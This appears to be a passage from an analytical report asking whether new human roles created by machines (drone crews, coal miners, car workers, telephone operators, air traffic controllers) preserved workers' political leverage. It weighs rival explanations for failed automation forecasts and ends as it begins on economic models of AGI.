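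Analysis looks easier to automate than maintenance. The Board suggested in 2012 that software could help analysts cope with the growing amount of video, and a Council on Foreign Relations commentary describes a later Board study that called for autonomous analysis and interpretation. Maintenance involves physical work on aircraft that differ from one another and break in unexpected ways. CSIS thought that robots might do some routine servicing if manufacturers designed aircraft for it, and that software could reduce the work by predicting which parts would fail.

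Small drones avoid much of the maintenance because many fly only once. The work moves to the workshops and factories that build the replacements. Ukraine's produce millions of drones a year. Civilians can do these jobs, and many of the parts come from China. A government that fights this way still depends on many people, but they don't have to be its soldiers or even its citizens.

The first jobs to shrink are therefore mostly dangerous ones near the front, including holding forward positions and carrying supplies over the last few kilometers. Evacuating the wounded may follow, as Ukraine already uses drones to bring out soldiers whom ground teams can't reach. Supply and evacuation are support work, the part of the army that grew when machines reduced the share of fighters, and machines are now starting to do this work too.

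The Board wanted a person to keep deciding when to fire, and as another Council on Foreign Relations commentary noted, none of its ideas for smaller patrols involved automating the use of lethal force. Automating that decision would save very little labor, because one sensor operator and one pilot can fire a missile, whatever the size of the staff behind them. But the people who fire can also refuse. If five pilots fly five bombers, one refusal stops a fifth of the raid. A government that needs only one pilot for all five has to find just one person willing to carry out the order, and it needs no one's agreement if the drones fly without pilots.

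## Labor history: when new roles gave workers political power

Drone crews used their scarcity to get bonuses and more rest. Coal miners, railwaymen and dockers used their position to get laws passed, and the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that their strikes helped win voting rights and welfare for whole populations. This is the best case for claim B, that the people in new roles had leverage. Telephone operators, air traffic controllers and foreign workers in the Gulf's oil industry are harder cases for the claim, because they kept little power even though their work mattered a great deal.

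### Coal, railways and the vote

Until about 1800, people got nearly all their energy from crops, pasture, wood, wind and running water. These sources were scattered across the land, so no group of workers could cut them off. Steam engines replaced much human and animal muscle, but they ran on coal, and most coal came from a few districts such as South Wales and the Ruhr. As Mitchell (2009) explains in *Carbon democracy*, the coal then travelled along a small number of canals and railways to ports, factories and power stations. Many workers handled it at each junction. Britain had roughly 200,000 coal miners in 1850 and about 1.1 million in 1913.

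Earlier workers had wanted much the same things as the miners. In a passage from the book quoted in the blog post *Democracy and fossil fuels* (2017), Mitchell writes that they had lacked only "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen".

Mitchell's evidence is mostly about strikes. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries, and their strikes lasted much longer. A wave of coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard line and supporting labor reforms. In March 1890, he convened an international conference on labor standards in Berlin. On the day it opened, about 260,000 people in the coalfields of England and Wales went on strike.

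In 1914, troops and guards killed striking miners and members of their families at Ludlow, Colorado. The Rockefellers, who owned the mines, then hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labor minister, to find a better way of managing workers. In a 1918 report, King warned that a stoppage of coal and railways would paralyze a country "more effectively than any blockade in time of war". He later became prime minister and laid the foundations of Canada's welfare state. In Mitchell's account, industrialists and their political allies accepted welfare programs and universal suffrage partly because they expected them to weaken a labor movement that could cut off the energy supply.

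The strike rate is limited evidence of political power because it shows how ready people were to strike but not what they achieved. Tobacco workers had the second-highest rate, at about one and a half times the average, though no government feared a cigar shortage. Mitchell traces the miners' readiness to strike partly to the way they worked. In older mines, a pair of men cut coal in their own chamber, decided where to cut and rarely saw a supervisor, and many of their strikes defended this independence. Their position in the energy supply, by contrast, affected whether a strike worked.

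Historians have found that mining communities differed a good deal and had complicated dealings with their neighbors, employers and governments. Mitchell uses this finding against an older theory that miners struck so often because they lived in isolation. But it also poses a problem for Mitchell's own account, because miners in coalfields with a similar place in the energy supply got very different results. West Virginia supplied coal to much of the eastern United States, yet the mine owners, the local sheriff's men and finally federal troops defeated the miners' uprising of 1921, and the union nearly disappeared there for a decade.

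Results also varied within one country. In 1912 about a million British miners stopped work, and within weeks Parliament passed a minimum wage law for them. In 1925 the government put off another coal strike by subsidizing wages for nine months, and used the time to build up coal stocks and recruit volunteers. When the strike came in 1926, other unions joined but gave up after nine days. The miners stayed out for about six months more, then accepted lower pay and longer hours.

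The timing of major strikes matches the passage of labor laws better than the expansion of voting rights. Many British miners got the vote in 1884, six years before the great strike of 1890, and German men could vote for their national parliament from 1871. Prussia, which contained the Ruhr and Upper Silesian coalfields, had huge miners' strikes in 1889, 1905 and 1912, but it gave richer men more weight in state elections until defeat in war and a revolution ended that system in 1918. Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, two years after the government defeated the General Strike.

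Belgium fits Mitchell's argument better. A general strike in April 1893, in which miners were prominent, won every adult man a vote within about a week, although men with property or education received extra votes. Finland, which had no coal mines, adopted universal suffrage for men and women in 1906, after a general strike in which railwaymen took a leading part. Finland was then part of the Russian Empire, whose tsar had just lost a war with Japan and faced a revolution at home. Workers who could stop coal or trains could win political rights, but they did so in fewer places than Mitchell's argument suggests.

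### Why oil gave workers less power

Oil comes to the surface under its own pressure, so producing it takes fewer workers than mining coal with the same energy content. Those workers are above ground, where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did for coal, and a ship that burns oil needs no stokers. Two million tons of oil a year passed through Tripoli in Lebanon in the 1940s, but one cotton mill there employed four times as many people as the pipeline terminal and refinery together.

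Oil is also easier to transport than coal. In 1912 almost 90 percent of British coal exports went to nearby parts of Europe and the Mediterranean, so a customer whose usual mines were on strike had few other suppliers. From the 1920s on, producers exported 60 to 80 percent of their oil, mostly by sea. Tankers often left port without a final destination, and their owners could redirect them if a strike closed one oilfield. Owners could also register ships in countries with weak labor laws. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree, in which everything passes through one trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid, in which energy can take another path.

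Oil workers did find places where they could stop the flow of oil. In 1948 strikers in Iraq closed the K3 pumping station, where the pipeline from Kirkuk divided into branches for Haifa and Tripoli. K3 also supplied fuel to the other pumping stations, so the union posted guards to keep fuel from leaving. After two weeks the company surrounded the station with machine guns and armored cars and cut off its food. The strikers set out to march 250 kilometers to Baghdad, but police trapped them at Fallujah, sent the workers back and imprisoned the leaders. The strikers had found a point as vital as any British railway junction, but their government could use force on them with little harm to itself.

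Mitchell makes the stronger claim that Europe turned to oil partly because American planners wanted to weaken its coal miners. After the Second World War, the planners diverted scarce steel to a pipeline from Saudi Arabia to the Mediterranean, and gave weakening the miners as one of their reasons. But Western Europe was also badly short of fuel, so the planners would have had a reason to send oil even without the miners' strikes.

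Two later British miners' strikes support the argument about substitutes. In the winter of 1973–74 the miners cut back production and then struck, just as the price of oil quadrupled. The government put industry on a three-day week to save electricity, called an election and lost it. When the miners struck again in 1984, the government had built up large coal stocks. Power stations burned far more oil than usual, many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and the union gave up after a year. The miners' work was much the same in both strikes, but the country could do without it for longer in the second.

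### The workers who could stop the line

Unlike coal miners, assembly-line workers were neither skilled nor hard to supervise, yet they became some of the most effective strikers of the twentieth century. In *Forces of Labor*, Silver (2003) explains this by distinguishing several kinds of power. Marketplace bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, because a skill is scarce or unemployment is low. Workplace bargaining power comes from holding a position where one group's stoppage also stops many others. Workers can also have associational power through their unions and parties.

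The assembly line reduced workers' bargaining power in the labor market, because employers could hire people with no industrial experience. But it raised their bargaining power in the workplace, because everyone's work depended on everyone else's. A few people could stop a line, one stopped plant could halt the others that used its parts, and a strike at a large company could hurt a national economy.

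The best-known example is the strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, which began on December 30, 1936. Unemployment was high and the car workers' union was weak, so by the usual measures the workers had little bargaining power. A determined minority sat down inside two body plants and refused to leave. Strikers later occupied the plant that made most of Chevrolet's engines. General Motors' output fell from 50,000 cars in December, or more than 11,000 a week, to 125 in the first week of February. By March 12 the company had signed a contract covering twenty plants.

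Because the strikers were inside the plants, General Motors could not bring in replacements and needed the state to clear the buildings. Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, sent the National Guard to keep order but did not let it evict anyone. The assembly line let the workers stop production, and Murphy's refusal to evict them gave the stoppage time to take effect.

Silver and a research group searched the indexes of the *New York Times* and *The Times* of London for every mention of labor unrest in the world from 1870 to 1996, and found 91,947. They recorded a strike once for each article that mentioned it, so large conflicts counted for more. Newspapers cover strikes at home far more closely than strikes abroad, so the group took its American figures only from the London paper and its British figures only from the New York one.

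To check the results, the researchers identified years in seven countries when mentions rose at least 50 percent above the average of the previous five years and also exceeded the country's long-run average. They compared these years with labor histories and any available statistics. The method caught nearly all the recognized turning points. It did worse just after the Second World War, when a paper shortage shrank *The Times*, and it probably misses much quiet resistance, such as deliberate slowdowns. Silver presents the data as a guide to when and where unrest rose, not as a count of strikes.

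In the car industry, unrest moved from country to country along with production. North America accounted for 75 percent of mentions of unrest in the 1930s and 1940s but only 15 percent in the 1970s. Northwestern Europe's share rose from 23 percent to almost half in the 1960s and 1970s. The share of a group of rapidly industrializing countries, including Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, rose from 3 percent in the 1970s to 40 percent in the 1990s. Silver found that the big waves had much in common, though they happened decades apart and in very different societies. They began suddenly, usually used sit-down strikes or other stoppages at sensitive points, and relied mostly on recent migrants or their children.

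Strikes will be more common where there are more car workers, so the move alone doesn't show that assembly lines gave workers power. The way companies organized the work also seems to have mattered. Japan's car industry grew enormously without a major strike wave. Silver explains this by the labor unrest just after World War II, before the industry took off. The car companies responded to it by guaranteeing jobs to a core of workers and buying many of their parts from layers of cheaper subcontractors.

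In some countries, car workers won political influence as well as higher pay. In 1978 metalworkers in the car plants around São Paulo went on strike in defiance of Brazil's military government, which had banned most strikes. Two years later their union leader, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, helped found the Workers' Party. Military rule ended in 1985, and Lula became president in 2003. In South Africa, Black car workers who could not vote helped build the unions that opposed apartheid. In South Korea, mass protests in June 1987 forced the government to promise free presidential elections before the large strikes in the car plants and shipyards that summer.

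Companies tried to avoid such workers. General Motors bought an engine plant in Buffalo in 1937 so that it would depend less on Flint. In the 1970s it built or planned fourteen plants in the American South, where unions were weak. The union struck at seven carefully chosen plants in 1979, threatened production of the company's two best-selling models, and got the national contract extended to the southern plants. The car companies then moved more production abroad. Workers at the new plants gained the same kind of leverage, but by Silver's account the bargaining power of American car workers collapsed in the 1980s.

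### The telephone operators

The first female telephone operator in Boston started work in 1878. By 1920 American telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators, nearly all of them women, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By then AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. The number of operators needed grew faster than the number of customers, because each new subscriber could be connected to every existing one. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections.

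In 1919, New England's telephone operators showed how much power their position gave them. They wanted a new contract, but the federal official put in charge of the telephone system during the war would neither discuss one nor let the telephone companies negotiate. On April 15 they walked out, against the advice of the country's most prominent union leader. Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike* describes a region at a standstill and strikebreakers who could not keep the system working. According to the historians interviewed for GBH's *The More Things Change* (2016), cab drivers and hotel workers refused to serve the replacements, and the largely Irish police force arrested no picketers. Within a week the operators had a raise and the right to bargain collectively.

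The telephone operators struck again four years later and lost. *Phone Girls in Grim Fight Against the Bell Combine* (Simons, 1923), a report from a Communist newspaper, describes a company that was trying to crush the strike and favored a "company union" under its own influence. The job had not changed, but the wave of postwar strikes had passed, and the operators had lost much of their support from other workers. By 1938 their union no longer existed.

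AT&T's engineers began recommending automatic switching for large cities in 1917, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). This was two years before the 1919 strike, which Mass Moments says made the company decide to reduce its dependence on operators by introducing dial telephones. The engineers' main reason was that manual switching could not keep up with the growing network, although they also worried about operators' wages and a shortage of qualified operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares nearly 3,000 cities and finds that those with an operators' union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, against an average of 13 percent. A past strike made no clear difference, and city size mattered far more than either. Organizing may have hastened automation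 a little, but the company would have automated anyway.

After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The number of operators of all ages fell by nearly half. It didn't fall further because the company still needed people for long-distance calls, directory information and emergencies. Feigenbaum and Gross traced the women who lost these jobs through family trees that amateur genealogists had put online, which let them follow women who had changed their names at marriage. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid jobs.

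Younger women who entered the job market after the switch did better. They were as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, and more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Many of the secretaries worked in industries that had not employed any before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign of new work. New roles therefore replaced the old ones, which fits claim A. But a secretary in one of many offices could not shut down a region, so young women lost the leverage that had made the 1919 strike work.

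Automation was also slow. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the automatic switch in 1889, and AT&T replaced its last manual exchange for local calls in 1978. Billing, numbering, customer service and the telephones were all designed for calls handled by an operator, so the company had to change each of them first. It needed operators for decades after a machine could do their central task. This dependence gave operators little bargaining power once their independent unions were gone. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, and the company had long experience of training replacements.

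### Governments that replaced their workers

Air traffic controllers are much harder to replace than operators because they take years to train, and airlines can't run a normal schedule without them. On August 3, 1981, about 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers in the United States walked out, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. Their union, PATCO, had endorsed Ronald Reagan for president the year before.

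Federal employees had no right to strike. According to *PATCO Strike*, Reagan gave the striking air traffic controllers 48 hours to return, then dismissed 11,359 of them and withdrew their union's legal recognition. The government also banned the strikers from being rehired and began taking applications for their jobs on August 17.

The government could do this because it had prepared. ABA Journal's *Reagan fires air traffic controllers* reports that officials and airlines had drawn up detailed plans long before, and that traffic was back to 75 percent of normal within two days. UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike* counts about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 non-striking controllers and 900 military controllers in the temporary workforce. Many of them worked sixty hours a week. If all 5,900 had done so, they would have worked about 354,000 hours a week, roughly half of what 17,272 people work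 at forty hours each. They handled three quarters of the traffic with about half the labor, partly because airlines cut flights at the busiest times of day.

Controllers as a group were indispensable, but the government could lose two thirds of them and still run most flights. The strike had to do enough harm to change the government's mind, and a 25 percent cut in traffic did not. Passengers also mostly blamed the strikers. Many of the replacements later formed their own union, but it could not legally strike.

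The Gulf oil states had also faced strikes, but they avoided the problem by recruiting workers abroad. In Saudi Arabia, workers at Aramco, the American-owned oil company, struck for ten days in 1953 over pay, conditions and racial segregation in company housing. The government promised reforms and put the oilfields under martial law. In 1956 the workers called a general strike and demanded a constitution, unions and political parties. Aramco's security department identified the leaders to the Saudi police, who imprisoned or deported them.

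Today foreigners hold around nine out of ten jobs in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, working as petroleum engineers, refinery technicians and building laborers. They can't vote, and most need a job to keep their residence permit, so a worker who strikes risks expulsion. The threat of expulsion may matter more than the lack of a vote, since citizens in neighboring Saudi Arabia don't elect their national government either. Like the contractors who supplied the American army in Iraq, these workers can bargain over pay, and those with the scarcest skills earn a lot, but they have no way to turn that bargaining power into political demands.

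Kuwait is an extreme case of a government replacing workers it had depended on for decades. About 400,000 Palestinians lived there before Iraq invaded in 1990, and many were teachers, engineers and civil servants. The Palestinian leadership sympathized with Iraq, and after the war Kuwait forced most Palestinians out, leaving only about 30,000. Within a few years Kuwait had replaced them, mostly with other foreigners.

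### When a new role gives leverage

The strikers who won had several things in common. Their work was essential to someone who could grant their demands. Substitutes were scarce and slow to train, or could not reach the workplace. The strikes did damage quickly, before stocks or temporary workers could soften the effect. The workers could organize, and they had enough political standing that jailing, dismissing or deporting them would hurt the government politically. Autor and colleagues use two of these conditions to explain pay, arguing that expertise has market value only if it is both necessary and scarce, but political power seems to require more than these two.

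Political standing usually comes from the vote, but not always. Boston's telephone operators could not vote for governor in 1919, but their fathers and brothers could, and some of these men marched with the strikers in army uniform. Black South African car workers could not vote for the government either, but its repression of them led to lost production and left it increasingly isolated abroad.

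| Workers | Essential work | Substitutes scarce | Stoppage hurt quickly | Could organize | Political standing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British miners, 1912 | Yes | Yes | Within weeks | Yes | Yes | Minimum wage law |
| British miners, 1926 | Yes | Partly | No, large stocks | Yes | Yes | Lower pay, longer hours |
| Flint car workers, 1937 | Yes, to the company | No, but strikers held the plants | Within weeks | Yes | Yes | Union contract |
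| New England operators, 1919 | Yes | Yes, for a few days | At once | Yes | Through allies | Raise and bargaining rights |
| New England operators, 1923 | Yes | No | Not enough | Partly | Fewer allies | Strike failed |
| Iraqi pipeline workers, 1948 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, at great risk | Little | Leaders imprisoned |
| US air traffic controllers, 1981 | Yes | Yes, but a stopgap crew existed | Only in part | Yes, but no right to strike | Little public support | Dismissed |
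| Foreign workers in the Gulf | Yes | No, employers recruit worldwide | Rarely tried | Barely | None | Wages only |

The conditions come from the cases in the table, so the table can't test them. Its judgments are also rough, especially about how easily workers could be replaced. Car workers in Flint seemed easier to replace than air traffic controllers, but the car workers won their strike and the controllers lost theirs. For strikers, it matters only whether they can be replaced during the strike, not over several years.

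A machine can make a job essential and let a few workers stop everyone else's work, but it doesn't give them a union, allies or a government that hesitates to use force. These usually had other sources, such as wartime labor shortages, earlier extensions of the vote or neighbors who would not drive strikebreakers to work. Acemoglu and Johnson reached a similar conclusion about wages in the British cotton industry.

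Where the conditions did hold, a fairly small group could win gains for many others. British miners were never more than about a tenth of the workforce, but the welfare measures that Mitchell credits partly to strikes in coal and transport also covered people outside those industries. So the small numbers in many new roles, such as drone crews or workers with technology-linked job titles, don't by themselves rule out claim B. But a small group is also easier to bypass. Employers and governments responded to workers' leverage with oil, coal stocks, plants in other regions and trained reserves, though how long this took varied widely. British coal miners had leverage, on and off, for most of a century, while the New England operators had it for about four years.

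## Comparing explanations: was this the main reason?

Machines created new roles, and in some places coal miners, railwaymen and car workers used theirs to win political concessions. This alone does not establish claim C, that new roles were the main reason the forecasts failed. A new role was the main reason only if the forecast would probably have come true without it.

To test whether the new roles were the main reason, we can imagine a world in which machines did that work too. If tanks had driven and repaired themselves, could governments have done without most of their people? This comparison is useful because it resembles what general-purpose AI might do. If we instead imagine tanks standing idle because nobody can drive or repair them, we learn only that the army needed drivers and mechanics.

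This test can rule out a cause that was sufficient on its own. If a bridge hangs from two cables and either could hold it alone, cutting one won't bring it down, so by this test neither cable is the main reason the bridge stays up. Likewise, new roles might have been enough to make a forecast fail, even if it would have failed anyway for another reason. Anyone who wants to know what would happen if new roles stopped appearing needs to know about any such reason.

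### Other reasons the forecasts might have failed

Some of the machines did less than people expected. *Reflections on Violence*, by the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), repeated a prediction that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". No army was close to building such soldiers, and more than fifty years later Ukraine was short of infantry even though it had drones and ground robots. Machines that worked could also spread slowly. AT&T replaced its last manual local exchange 89 years after the invention of the automatic switch. As long as a machine can't do the job, people keep their old roles and don't need new ones.

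Wars between great powers kept governments short of people regardless of what machines they had. In data collected by Onorato and colleagues, Britain conscripted soldiers from 1916 to 1918 and from 1939 to 1960, and the United States did so in 1917–18 and from 1940 to 1973. Both countries had tanks but no conscription throughout the 1920s and most of the 1930s. They brought conscription back as war approached and kept it for much of the Cold War. Great-power conflict explains the demand for soldiers, and for workers in wartime, better than the number of machines does, but it doesn't explain why people kept their political rights after the armies shrank.

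People can also keep their jobs because customers buy far more of what they make. Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) reports that output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold because cloth had been expensive and was getting cheaper. The industry therefore needed more than three times as much labor. Without the extra sales, it would have lost about 29 of every 30 jobs. In Bessen's model, each 1 percent rise in output per hour cuts the price by 1 percent and changes employment by (ε − 1) percent, where ε is the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls 1 percent. If ε is 2, employment grows 1 percent. If ε is 0.5, because most people already have enough cloth, employment falls 0.5 percent. Tending a power loom was a new role, but demand determined how many people had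 it.

Rulers, including dictators, also needed people to run the state. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) quotes Arendt's argument that only robot soldiers could change this, by letting "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he liked. Police and officials are a small part of the population, but far more people pay taxes. About 4 million Americans paid federal income tax in 1939 and about 43 million in 1945. Research cited by Onorato and colleagues suggests that rulers have long had a reason to consult taxpayers, because those who sought consent through representative assemblies could raise more revenue. These needs don't depend on machines creating new roles, although tax revenue does depend on people having wages.

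Weaker opponents found cheap ways to resist expensive armies. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) covers 286 wars from 1800 to 2005 in which rebels fought as guerrillas and at least 1,000 people died in battle. Great powers won nearly 81 percent of those before the First World War and 40 percent of those after it. They counted a war as a win only if the government destroyed the rebel organization or made no political concessions. Lyall and Wilson mainly blame mechanization for the decline. Armies that lived off the land had to deal with local people constantly and learned who supported whom. Armies that brought their supplies with them lost this contact and found it harder to tell rebels from everyone else.

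Many people already had votes, unions and parties when the machines arrived. Turchin, who studies the causes of political instability, makes this point using Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. Horses had no social power, so replacing them caused no political trouble, but workers could vote, organize and rebel, and governments had to take this into account. This explanation partly overlaps with the one about new roles, because some people had won the vote with the help of earlier roles, as Belgian miners did in 1893. New roles in one generation may therefore have protected the next, even if the next generation's own new roles gave it no leverage.

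A warning can also persuade people to prevent what it predicts. Doughty, in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army* (1974), argues that France rejected de Gaulle's plan more because of republican fears about professional soldiers than because of any judgment about tanks. From 1928 to 1935 conscripts served only one year, and French law described the peacetime army as a training force. The need for drivers or mechanics played no part in the decision to reject the plan.

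### Tanks and mass armies

New roles explain more about mechanized armies than about any of the other cases. The American army in Europe in 1945 had eight support troops for every five fighters. At home, factory employment grew by more than half between 1939 and 1943, largely to make weapons and vehicles. Machines that built, drove and repaired themselves would have let the United States fight the same war with far fewer people.

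A mass army would still have been necessary even if machines had done the work of all 1.3 million support troops. That would have left 828,000 fighters, about eight times as many people as de Gaulle had asked for, and most of them did not fight in tanks. This calculation is generous to the effect of new roles, because many support troops did work that armies had needed long before they had engines.

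Tanks worked much as their promoters had said. According to Doughty, France had 2,431 tanks on the western front in May 1940 and Germany had 2,439. Germany concentrated its ten armored divisions, while France spread its armored divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies. France lost within six weeks, and its parliament handed power to Marshal Pétain, so keeping a citizen army did not save the Republic. But nobody had shown that tanks could win a long war between great powers without a mass army, and de Gaulle didn't claim they could. He wanted reserves behind his professional soldiers, whom he called the "vanguard of the mobilized nation".

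Of the people in the new roles, military mechanics had very little leverage, as the Army showed when it moved support troops into the infantry. Arms workers had more, and American unions gained several million members during the war. Still, the forecast of small armies would probably have been wrong in the 1940s even without the new roles, because governments needed riflemen and had too few tanks to replace them.

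### The atomic bomb

New human roles explain least in the case of the atomic bomb. If fully automatic plants had produced the bombs, colonial governments would have had the same weapon and the same trouble using it against rebels who lived among the people those governments claimed to govern. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960, during a war with Algerian nationalists, and accepted Algeria's independence in 1962. India became independent in 1947, when only the United States had the bomb. Since long before the bomb existed, Britain had governed India largely through Indian soldiers, police and clerks, and Gandhi's campaigns of non-cooperation threatened to take that help away.

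Orwell thought the trend toward despotism might reverse if someone found a weapon, or a method of fighting, that did not require huge industrial plants. Guerrilla war was such a method. Mao's armies were already using it when Orwell wrote, and by Lyall and Wilson's count rebels did much better in the twentieth century, when armies had tanks and aircraft, than in the nineteenth.

It is less clear whether mechanization caused the change. The political scientist Paul MacDonald argues that nineteenth-century colonial governments won because they had strong political will, local collaborators, little interference from other states and the freedom to choose their battles. If he is right, politics changed more than warfare did. But Lyall and Wilson found almost the same decline among smaller states, from 80 percent to 33 percent, which is harder to explain by the politics of great-power empires.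 In *Rage and the Machines* (2023), Mehrl found no relationship between mechanization and the number of civilian killings in 1989–2016. Mechanized armies might be expected to kill more civilians if they struggle to identify rebels, although their greater fighting ability could have offset this. The staff of the bomb project are not relevant to either explanation.

### The computer and the robot

*The Triple Revolution* predicted trouble soon, but unemployment fell below 4 percent within two years. New kinds of jobs usually start with few workers, so they probably didn't absorb millions of people that fast. Vietnam War spending and a large tax cut, which President Johnson signed about a month before the memorandum came out, explain the drop better. The machines were also less capable than the signers believed.

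The warning led to some action, but too late to explain the recovery. Congress created a national commission on automation in August 1964. When the commission reported in early 1966, unemployment was already around 4 percent, and its proposal for a minimum family income did not become law.

New roles may have mattered more over the next two decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks raised demand for labor by about 0.47 percent a year until 1987. Without those tasks, and with nothing else changed, demand in 1987 would have been roughly 10 percent lower. That would have been a serious loss, but most people would still have had work. Workers in 1964 also had leverage from existing unions rather than from new jobs with computers.

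Leontief's forecast covers a longer period, so new roles had more time to make a difference. About 60 percent of Americans aged 16 and over had a job in 2023, compared with about 58 percent in 1983. Autor and colleagues counted new kinds of job directly and found that around 18 percent of workers had one introduced since 1970. If all those jobs had vanished and nobody who held one had found other work, about 49 percent of adults would have been working. Removing only the new jobs linked to technology, which about 6 percent of workers held, gives 57 percent, close to the 1983 figure.

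Both results overstate the loss in one way, because most of these people would have taken older kinds of job, probably for less pay. They understate it in another, because some people who look after machines have old job titles. But new work in general, including jobs that no machine required, seems to have mattered more than looking after machines.

Rising demand did not preserve jobs in every industry. Bessen reports that production jobs in American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, while those in steelmaking fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Trade explains part of this, but once people had most of the cloth they wanted, higher productivity meant fewer workers. Spending moved to other things, including health care and restaurant meals, which needed people in both old and new jobs. Leontief's prediction that human labor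 would lose its importance, as horses had, would probably have failed even without the new roles, though wages might have been much lower.

| Forecast | Did the machine work as forecast? | Did new roles appear? | Did their holders have leverage? | Would the forecast have failed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank armies, 1930s | In battle, yes | Yes, in the army and in factories | Soldiers little, arms workers some | Probably, but with much smaller armies |
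| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Between great powers, yes; against revolts, no | Yes, more than 100,000 in the American project | No sign that it affected the outcome | Almost certainly |
| Cybernation, 1964 | Much less than predicted | Yes, but few by 1966 | Some, mostly through existing unions | Probably, in the 1960s |
| Computers and robots, 1983 | Partly | Yes, though most workers kept older kinds of job | Some over pay, little political | Probably, perhaps with lower wages |

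The last column is a judgment about what would have happened under different conditions, and it is most reliable for the bomb. The calculations for workers assume that removing one kind of job leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. But a large fall in wages would also have reduced what people could buy, as *The Triple Revolution* warned. The "probably" for Leontief is therefore less certain than the one for the tank.

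### Forecasts that were partly right

On army size, Fuller was early rather than wrong. His forecast of small professional armies looked wrong in 1945, but by 2005 it described the armies of several major powers fairly well. Onorato and colleagues found that wartime mobilization after 1970 returned to levels similar to those before the railway age. The Soviet Union still planned to push a mass army quickly across Europe, but by the late 1970s some of its planners feared that American precision weapons would make this impossible.

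The United States and France remained democracies after their armies shrank, so people can stop being necessary in one respect without losing political power. But both governments still needed most of their citizens to work and pay taxes, and their armies have been small for only a few decades. Their experience doesn't show what would happen in a country that no longer needed people for work or taxes either.

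The forecasts of displacement were also partly right about some groups. Turchin points out that American men without college degrees have had stagnant real wages since the late 1970s, and that their life expectancy has fallen more recently. He holds technology only partly responsible. He cites economists who found that declining worker power did more to hold wages down than supply and demand did, and he argues that the Democratic Party came to serve educated professionals more than workers. If he is right, these men became worse off partly because they had already lost power, whereas the forecasters had expected machines to take the work first and political weakness to follow.

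### Four cases and eight explanations

With eight explanations (the new roles and seven rivals) and only four cases, almost any mixture of explanations can be made to fit. The cases are also not independent. The Second World War, the Cold War and the long postwar boom affected more than one of them, and nearly all the evidence comes from rich Western countries, above all the United States.

The choice of cases is also a problem, because these forecasts are famous partly for having failed. Even if nobody had chosen them for that reason, four failures would be weak evidence about the next forecast. If each had an even chance of coming true, all four would still fail one time in sixteen. Arendt's robot soldiers would be a fifth failure, though that forecast failed because there was no working machine. The British handloom weavers would count on the other side, since the power loom left them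 with little bargaining power, although cotton manufacturing as a whole still needed large numbers of people.

Drones are another possible case, but it isn't yet clear whether they will reduce the need for soldiers. According to the blog Noahpinion, in *The future of war is the future of society*, they are becoming the infantryman's basic weapon and replacing artillery, so the technology works, at least in the war in Ukraine. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns that taking people off the battlefield could put civilians at greater risk and make wars harder to stop. Ukraine still can't find enough soldiers, but that doesn't show that mass armies will remain necessary. France called up millions of soldiers in 1939 and ended conscription more than sixty years later.

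## Economic models in which AI can do the new tasks too

New tasks keep people necessary only if people do them. The task model in the second section assumes that they do, because Acemoglu and Restrepo count only tasks that suit people as new tasks. In *The race between machines and humans*, they also use this idea to answer Leontief's comparison of workers to horses, writing that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex activities.

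Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, objects that this assumes, without showing it, that people will be the best choice for whatever work a growing economy turns out to need. He calls this the "superiority assumption". If cheap displaced workers give firms a reason to invent new tasks, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, cheap displaced horses should have led firms to invent new tasks for horses, but they did not. By then machines could do nearly everything a horse could do, and horses would not have been worth employing on the old scale at any price. Susskind thinks it reasonable to assume that people are still far from that point, but he thinks this assumption becomes less reasonable each time machines take over another ability.

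He makes the same objection to the idea that richer customers will always create jobs by buying more and different things. Their spending helps workers only if people are the cheapest way to make those things. The most valuable American company in 1964, AT&T, had 758,611 employees, while Apple had 132,000 in 2018. The example is weaker than it looks, since Apple's suppliers employ many people to assemble its phones.

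The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new tasks are really new. They break work into very small steps and argue that a new job only combines old steps in a new way. A "prompt engineer", who writes instructions for AI systems, decides what result is wanted, writes a request, reads the answer, judges it and decides whether to try again. People could do all of that long before AI systems existed. If Korinek and Suh are right, the tank needed human mechanics because no machine of the time could do the steps in a mechanic's job. An AI that can do the steps in existing jobs would also be able to do most new jobs as soon as they appear.

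### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops the assumption that had protected workers in his earlier research with Acemoglu. He defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

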